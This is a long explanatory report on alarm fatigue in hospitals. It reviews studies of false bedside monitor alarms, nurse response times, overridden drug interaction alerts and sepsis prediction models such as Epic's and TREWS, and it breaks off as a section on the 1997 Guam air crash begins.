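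A bedside monitor reads the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the chest, and it can also track breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm or displays a message when a measurement crosses a limit or when its software detects a dangerous heart rhythm.

### One month in five intensive care units

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), recorded every alarm in the medical center's five adult intensive care units. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. About 85% of these were silent text messages, because the hospital allowed sound only for alarms it considered clinically important. The other 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

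Four nurse scientists then judged whether each of the 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms was true or false. They examined seven views of each patient's heart signal, and the blood pressure and oxygen readings where these helped. They counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if, for example, any view showed a heartbeat or the blood pressure had not dropped. When two of them rated the same 300 alarms independently, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

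| Alarm | What the software looks for | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | no heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | rapid waves without distinct beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | the same, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
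| Pause | no heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | three or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |

These percentages are shares of alarms, so the precision was about 11%. The false alarm rate may still have been very low, since the patients were monitored for 48,173 hours and nearly all of that time was harmless.

One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, almost 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

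### Why the monitors were wrong

The software counts heartbeats by looking for the tall spike that each beat makes in the signal. If the spike is small, the software misses it, and the monitor signals a slow or stopped heart. The patient with 5,725 alarms had small spikes in the views from the limbs but tall enough spikes in the view from the chest. The UCSF researchers found a visible beat in at least one view for 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms.

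Better use of the same signal could therefore remove many errors. If the software had dropped the false asystole alarms in which some view showed a beat, and no true ones, the precision of asystole alarms would have risen from 33% to about 80%. But when the lower chambers of the heart stop, the upper chambers may still produce small waves, and a monitor that counted these as beats would stay silent during a cardiac arrest. The American standard for monitors therefore calls for them to ignore waves below 0.15 millivolts. Manufacturers tend to set the cutoff higher, for example at 0.5 millivolts, which makes this miss less likely but causes more false alarms.

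Movement caused other errors. A patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes in a way that looks like ventricular tachycardia. Sometimes six of the seven views showed the false rhythm and only one showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two views, so a nurse looking at it could easily make the same mistake as the software. Nurses could print all seven, but this took time. A person reviewing a detector's flag can correct it only if they have information that the detector lacked or ignored.

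Pacemakers and certain conduction problems in the heart widen the spike, so ordinary beats resemble beats from the lower chambers. The monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers, but nurses had switched it on for only a third of them. The researchers rated the signal as poor in only 9% of the false alarms, so poor signals from loose or dried-out electrodes mattered less than they had expected.

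Many other alarms came from limits that did not suit the patient. One patient had a lasting irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation, with a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's default limit was 130, and nobody changed it. Over six days, the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. Together, these came to 211 alarms an hour.

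### True alarms that needed no response

The researchers confirmed 502 of the ventricular tachycardia alarms as true. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Guidelines recommend treating the rhythm only when it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Only 12 of the remaining 168 episodes lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Three of those five had asked not to be resuscitated.

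If the monitor had waited 30 seconds before sounding, it would have avoided nearly all of the alarms that needed no treatment, but it would also have delayed the alarm by half a minute in each of the 12 emergencies. The researchers rejected this as too extreme and suggested a 10-second wait, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms.

Some alarms stayed in use after doctors had abandoned the belief behind them. In the 1960s, doctors thought that single extra beats from the lower chambers led to fatal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to give drugs when the beats became frequent. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. In one month of 2013, the UCSF monitors still flagged extra beats 854,901 times, a third of all alarms, though without sound. The hospital could not just discard these alarms, because in patients on certain drugs the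 beats can warn of a lethal rhythm. The researchers suggested an alarm that combines the extra beats with a measure of the drug's effect on the heart.

### A death and the case for alarm fatigue

In 2010, newspapers reported the death of a monitored patient at a prestigious American medical center. The monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency, took the nurses' failure to recall the alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue had contributed to the death.

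The agency inferred fatigue from what the staff could not remember, but nurses who were busy in other rooms might have given the same account. Even so, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, soon made alarm safety a national goal. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), which covered research up to April 2015, found that the arguments for this goal rested largely on anecdotes, incident reports and small studies. Of the nine studies it included on how nurses responded to alarms, only two related response times to the number of alarms.

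One of the two studies, led by Voepel-Lewis, timed responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest, but they were no slower for patients with many false alarms. The other study filmed nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

### Filming nurses in Philadelphia

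For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues placed up to six small cameras in the rooms of 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. They recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours and captured 5,070 alarms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Of the alarms about the children's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were non-actionable.

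The researchers then looked at alarms that might signal a life-threatening problem and sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. For each alarm, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Minutes until nurses had answered half of the alarms | Minutes until they had answered three-quarters |
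|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, responses slowed throughout. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, and the median was even a little shorter after 80 or more alarms. But the slowest ward responses got slower, and some alarms went unanswered for about an hour. An average would hide much of this delay, and a real emergency among these late-answered alarms would be the most likely to end badly. However, the busiest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

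Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how sick the children were. They also first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and they filmed only on weekdays during the day. Four nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras, which would have made the responses look better than usual.

The earlier alarms the researchers counted came from the same child, so nurses may have responded more slowly for a reason other than fatigue. A nurse who had answered forty of those alarms and found a loose sensor each time had good reason to expect another, and on this ward would nearly always be right. If the child then deteriorated, though, the delay would be just as dangerous as one caused by fatigue.

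### The larger study

Bonafide's team returned to one medical unit of the same hospital and filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The researchers stayed on one unit so they could film the same nurses repeatedly under different conditions. This time, a look at the central monitoring station also counted as a response.

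The cameras captured 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. That is a precision of about 0.4%, half that of the hypothetical detector that makes 10,000 decisions a day. Each child's monitor produced about 21 alarms an hour, but only about one actionable alarm every 11 hours of filming. A nurse with three such children would hear roughly one alarm a minute, too many to answer while doing any other work.

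This study was large enough to account for several influences at once, and it compared responses by the same nurse. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no measurable difference to response time, but other circumstances made a large one, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The typical response took 10.4 minutes overall, but 3.5 minutes if the nurse had only one patient. It took 5.5 minutes if the child had already needed treatment after an alarm, compared with 10.7 minutes otherwise. Nurses also came sooner when no family member was at the bedside, presumably because relatives can watch the child and call for help.

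Nurses took about 15% longer to respond with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. But they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*.

The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to non-actionable alarms may matter more than exposure in the last two hours. MacMurchy and colleagues had called the two-hour count a proxy for acute alarm fatigue, whereas chronic alarm fatigue would build up over months or years. Consistent with this idea, nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognizing which alarms can wait, and nobody measured how many alarms each nurse had heard in their career.

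The slowdown over a shift is just as hard to interpret, because total alarms heard and hours worked rise together. Either could cause the delay, as could other tasks that pile up towards the end of the day.

The larger, later study is the better guide to what happens on a ward. A quieter unit does not explain its null result, because its average number of alarms per hour was slightly higher than the earlier study's once the earlier team had excluded one extreme patient. The null result does not overturn the earlier finding for intensive care, where the slowdown was clearest and where no filming was done for the later study.

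### What nurses respond to

Nurses answered actionable alarms much faster, in less than a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the delays put no patient in danger and that Bonafide said the nurses had predicted well which alarms were important. Two outside commentators, Sowan and Reed, were less reassured and called the overall response times "astonishing", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*.

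The good result on actionable alarms is somewhat uncertain. An alarm counted as actionable if a clinician came and did something, so alarms that got a quick response were more likely to be counted. The researchers also counted unwitnessed emergencies, which reduces this bias but may not remove it. The sample was small too, with only 50 alarms. Even if nurses had handled all of them safely, the true share that they handle badly could be as high as 6%.

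Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found that nurses in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns were similarly selective. They monitored ten infants by video for 2,369 hours. When no nurse was in the room, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of the critical alarms. Nurses were more likely to respond to alarms for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and more likely to respond the longer an alarm lasted. They came faster for unstable infants and more slowly for chronically ill ones.

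The nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device and said they used the infant's history to decide whether to go. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, so many ended before anyone could have reached the room. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) likewise concluded that nurses rely on clinical context, and few of the observed responses led to treatment.

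This triage works because nurses have information that the monitor lacks, such as which child is getting worse, and because alarms come with a type, and some types are far more often serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments and measured how long staff took to confirm them. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Fifty more alarms an hour would add about 10 seconds for a low-severity alarm but less than half a second for a high-severity one. Staff seem to keep confirming high-severity alarms quickly when the load rises, although confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient.

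Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 articles, most of which relied on nurses' own reports. In one of them, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies regardless of their quality, so such figures are better evidence that nurses are familiar with the problem than of how often it harms patients. The deaths it describes also involve a different failure from slow response. In one case, staff had switched the alarms off after an operation and did not switch them back on, and nobody noticed when the patient stopped getting enough air.

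### Making fewer alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce the number of alarms by widening limits and adding delays, which raises the threshold for an alarm, and by improving the detector with better electrodes and software. They have also silenced alarms that never lead to treatment, with little loss, and taken stable patients off the monitor, which raises the base rate of real problems among those who remain.

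Efforts to improve the signal have had moderate effects. In a before-and-after study in the 2016 review, changing electrodes daily was associated with 46% fewer alarms per bed. A randomized trial found that disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for disconnected or failed leads than reusable ones, but about as many alarms from noise in the signal. This matches the UCSF finding that patients' ordinary movements cause many false alarms, which new electrodes will not prevent.

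Silencing whole classes of alarm can have a much larger effect. UCSF stopped sounding an alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say not to treat, and expected this alone to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Another hospital in the review reported that audible alarms on a heart unit fell by 89% after it widened limits and changed which alarms made a sound. On a children's ward, a package that included daily electrode changes, delays, wider limits and prompt removal of unneeded monitors cut alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day. Such projects change several things at once, so they can't show which change reduced the alarms.

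Fitting limits to each patient is harder, because someone has to keep doing it. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in a 56-bed intensive care unit of software that prompts nurses to adjust limits. If a nurse silenced the same alarm five times within 30 minutes, or the patient spent more than 20% of that time beyond a limit, the monitor gave the nurse the option to change the limit. The alarms covered by the software fell by only 4.7%, from about 92 to 87 per bed per day. Blood pressure alarms fell by 15.9%, but oxygen alarms did not fall. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit and lengthened the alarm delay two years earlier, which may have left less room for improvement. The study had no comparison unit, and some of the researchers worked for the monitor's manufacturer.

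Training can also improve how nurses respond without changing the alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. Even with the manual, they responded ineffectively to more than half, for example by silencing an alarm without looking for its cause.

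### Fewer alarms and patient harm

Low-oxygen alarms are the clearest example of the risk in reducing alarms. They are common and often brief. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit where 94% of the oxygen alarms were of lower priority, and two-thirds of those ended without anyone silencing them. Lowering the oxygen limit or lengthening the delay before the alarm sounds removes many such alarms.

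A randomized trial from 1997 compared the usual oxygen alarm limit of 90% with a limit of 85% in patients waking from anesthesia. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of these patients had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% of those with the usual limit. An alarm at 90% apparently gave nurses time to act before the level fell further. The researchers calculated that delaying alarms by 15 seconds would have reduced their number by about as much, but would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops. The trial did not measure lasting injury, so the harm to patients remains uncertain. Still, it shows that changing a threshold to reduce alarms can let more real problems develop.

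Wide alarm limits have also accompanied better outcomes. One hospital monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, using wide limits and alarm delays, and had only about 4 alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. The hospital had also extended monitoring to patients who had none before, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the alarm settings alone. Isolating their effect would require a comparison with the same monitoring at narrower limits.

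Most other projects are too small to show whether reducing alarms harms patients. The children's ward that cut its alarms to 40 a day reported no missed emergencies. Ruppel and colleagues found no deaths or resuscitations linked to alarms before or after the software arrived, with about 670 patients in each period. With so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 220, and a change that doubled a rarer harm would probably have gone unnoticed. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* describes wider limits, delays and better electrodes as promising but unproven, and recommends stronger studies that also look for unintended harm.

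## Prescribing and sepsis alerts in medical records

Electronic medical records interrupt clinicians with on-screen text. A clinician usually has to click on an alert before continuing, and the software logs the click, so researchers can study more than a million responses without the filming they needed for bedside alarms. But they can't tell from a click whether the clinician read the alert.

### Overriding a drug alert

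A drug-interaction alert appears when a doctor selects a medicine that could interact with another one the patient takes. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message describes the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. If the doctor places the order anyway, the software records an override.

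Clinicians override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Raters in those studies, such as pharmacists, judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
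| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Drugs risky for weak kidneys | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Raters who assessed the same overrides mostly agreed, so the wide ranges probably reflect differences between hospitals, alerts and standards for judging overrides. Newer data look similar. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

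An override rate this high can be appropriate. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other ten, the doctor had already dealt with the problem or the alert did not matter for that patient. A doctor who responded perfectly would override 91% of these alerts. But a doctor who overrode the one important alert and acted on one of the others would have the same override rate, so the rate alone cannot show whether doctors are responding carefully.

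Studies that examine individual overrides do find mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Doctors accepted 40%. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to some drug combinations. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of mistakes among all doctors may be lower.

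A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it. The two most common reasons doctors gave for overrides at the Saudi hospital were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did, most overrides followed the alert's advice. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* makes the same point about doctors who go ahead with an order and then stop one of the drugs or book a heart tracing.

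*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital that used alerts for drug combinations that the package inserts warned against. To override one, doctors had to contact a pharmacist, who explained the danger and gave them a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Because this process made it almost impossible to override by habit, most overriding was deliberate, at least in that hospital.

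### Repeated reminders

Two common explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts are that they have too much information to sort through and that they get used to alerts they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records held about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a test, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

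The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and practically no drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients accepted just as many reminders as the others, but the likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

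A 30% drop is large enough that more reminders can produce fewer responses in total. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, or 0.6 per visit. With four, the clinician accepts 14%, or 0.56, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. The median clinician in the study received 3.2, about the point where an extra reminder starts to reduce the total. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, but Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians and did not run an experiment, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. They do cite a randomized trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

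Repeats accounted for about a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. This looks like habit, but a doctor who has decided that a drug combination is safe for a patient may simply have little reason to decide differently at the next prescription. Either way, the repeats took up attention and almost never changed the decision.

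The researchers found little evidence that clinicians got used to particular reminders. They followed six new reminders for at least six months, and only the one for flu vaccines had acceptance that peaked early and then fell. They suspect this was because many patients had already been vaccinated at a pharmacy or another clinic by late in the season. But six reminders are too few to settle the question, and in an earlier study they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

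Timing probably matters too. The reminders in New York usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for another reason.

### Interrupting only for the most serious

A hospital with too many alerts can sort them into tiers by severity and interrupt doctors only for the top tier. The best-known evidence is Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, summarized in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug interaction alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them.

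Perfect acceptance of alerts is a reason for caution because it would also occur if the software refused to process the most dangerous drug combinations. In that case, the result would show only that the block works. With only two hospitals, any other difference between them could also have contributed.

Hospitals can also retire irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital did this. But the rate could fall by that much without anyone paying more attention. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital retires 50 of those 93, they still accept the same 7, now out of 50, and the override rate is 86%. The change would save them time without helping them catch anything more.

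Hospitals also have to decide which alerts belong in the top tier. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels of severity there should be or what to call them. The companies that supply the lists of interactions don't know the individual patient, so they rate each drug combination for a typical patient. A combination that is usually harmless may be dangerous for someone with a weak heart.

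Software can also learn which alerts a doctor usually overrides and stop showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible, as they have for tiers. But this software treats every override as correct. If it had learned from the heavy overriders in the Harvard practices, it would have suppressed the kinds of alerts they wrongly overrode. A splintering detector that learned from its reviewers' approvals would have the same weakness.

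These studies mostly measure clicks, so they cannot show whether an interaction harmed a patient after the hospital had removed the alert for it. Some harm is likely, because if ten out of eleven alerts in a class are useless, removing the class also removes the useful one. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* also relays a warning from van der Sijs and colleagues against switching off alerts for experienced doctors, who know about the interaction but still get distracted and forget.

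### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Drug alerts follow fixed rules, but hospitals also use models that estimate a patient's risk. Many of them predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives an estimate that each hour of delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%.

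Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of American hospitals use, supplies a sepsis model that rescores each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). The following table is based on the researchers' counts.

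| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Its false alarm rate, the share of stays without sepsis that it flagged, was 17%. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%.

Medical researchers often express precision as the number needed to evaluate, which is how many flagged patients a clinician has to examine to find one true case. It equals one divided by the precision, so here it is about 8. The article first printed 15, and news reports repeated that figure until the journal corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). About one stay in 15 involved sepsis, so a figure of 15 would mean the alert was no better than picking patients at random. With the correct figure,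 the alert roughly halved the number of patients a clinician had to examine to find one case.

The figure of 8 evaluations per case assumes that a clinician evaluates each patient once and counts sepsis at any time during the stay as a success. If clinicians instead reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation. That is a precision of 0.9%, the same as for the hypothetical detector that makes 10,000 decisions a day.

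Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. No threshold could have worked well, because the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

The model also caught only about a fifth of the patients with sepsis whose treatment was late, compared with a third of all patients with sepsis. Of the 843 patients it caught, 660 received antibiotics in time and 183 did not. Clinicians would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, about 60% received antibiotics in time, which leaves nearly 700 whom the model missed and clinicians treated late.

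The model's training may explain this. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told Michigan Medicine that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on these examples learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. He did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis. According to the essay *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to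 the same essay.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital system can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

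| Health system | Threshold | Visits with sepsis | False alarm rate | Precision per patient | Alerts per case of sepsis within 4 hours | Alerts per case of sepsis during the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 69 | 8 |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 60 | 4 |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 24 | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 43 | 4 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. At Michigan, its hit rate was 60%, compared with 33% in the 2021 study, at the same false alarm rate. But precision hardly changed, because the second study counted fewer patients as having sepsis. With the 2021 study's base rate of 6.6%, the new version's precision would have been about 20%.

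The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss far more cases or get far more false alarms than it expected. The model could not give reliable scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count was available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition before then, and the study left them out. If they count as misses, the hit rate there falls from 60% to about 42%.

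Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low because removing repeats did not make the model better at recognizing sepsis. They suggest that nurses or teams check flagged patients before anyone acts. Their study was not designed to measure whether the new version saves lives.

### Sepsis alerts linked to better survival

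*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of other sepsis alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Some of that reduction may be due to care that was already improving. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in three English hospital groups. Mortality was lower after each group introduced a screening tool, but after adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two groups.

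The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is one of the most precise sepsis alert systems. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, after feedback from clinicians, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting. The system also accounts for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. It flagged at most 7% of 469,419 hospital visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, or about one in 2.6. This is not fully comparable with the Michigan figure, because the clinicians who received the TREWS alerts also judged whether they were right.

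*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients whom the system also marked as high risk, and notes that several of the study's researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, and a team with time to confirm an alert probably also has time to give better care in general. The comparison is therefore better evidence about fast responses than about the software.

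*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego that reduces false alarms by labeling some patients "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. It is designed to do this when patients are unlike those in its training data or have missing or faulty measurements. A splintering detector would flag such a patient, but COMPOSER raises no alarm, which is reasonable when nurses and doctors are watching the patient anyway.

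In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients with sepsis treated before and after two emergency departments began sending nurses alerts from the COMPOSER model, 6,217 patients in all. Mortality fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. A before-and-after study cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes in the same period.

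Randomized trials give stronger evidence, but the first ones were small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which the software flagged possible sepsis and notified a pharmacist. With the alerts, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5.

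The largest trial, SCREEN (summarized by Critical Care Reviews), covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The software ran on every ward, but staff could not see the alerts until their ward switched to visible ones, which happened in random order. Where alerts were visible, nurses acknowledged them for 73% of flagged patients. The screen guided staff through an assessment and recommended tests and treatment.

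Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without visible alerts. After adjustment for ward and period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. The adjustment matters because patients in the visible-alert group tended to be admitted later in the trial, when COVID-19 was more common. On admission, 11.8% of them had it, compared with 5.2% of the others. The estimated benefit therefore depends on whether the statistical model accounted correctly for the pandemic. Sensible Medicine criticized the published article for not discussing whether an effect this small in absolute terms mattered to patients.

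SCREEN also suggests that acting on alerts can cause harm. Flagged patients on wards with visible alerts were about twice as likely to receive intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and more of them received new antibiotics. After adjustment, the odds of starting kidney replacement therapy were 20% higher on those wards, and the odds of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher. If the extra treatment caused these problems, false alarms harmed some patients even though the staff were attentive.

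## Altitude and collision warnings in air traffic control, and alert queues in computer security

Most hospitals that reduced their alarms had too few patients to show whether the change harmed anyone. In air traffic control, investigators of a 1997 crash worked out what a warning system would have done if nobody had restricted it.

### The altitude warning at Guam

Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, flew into a hill about three miles from the airport while coming in to land on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, published its findings in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000).

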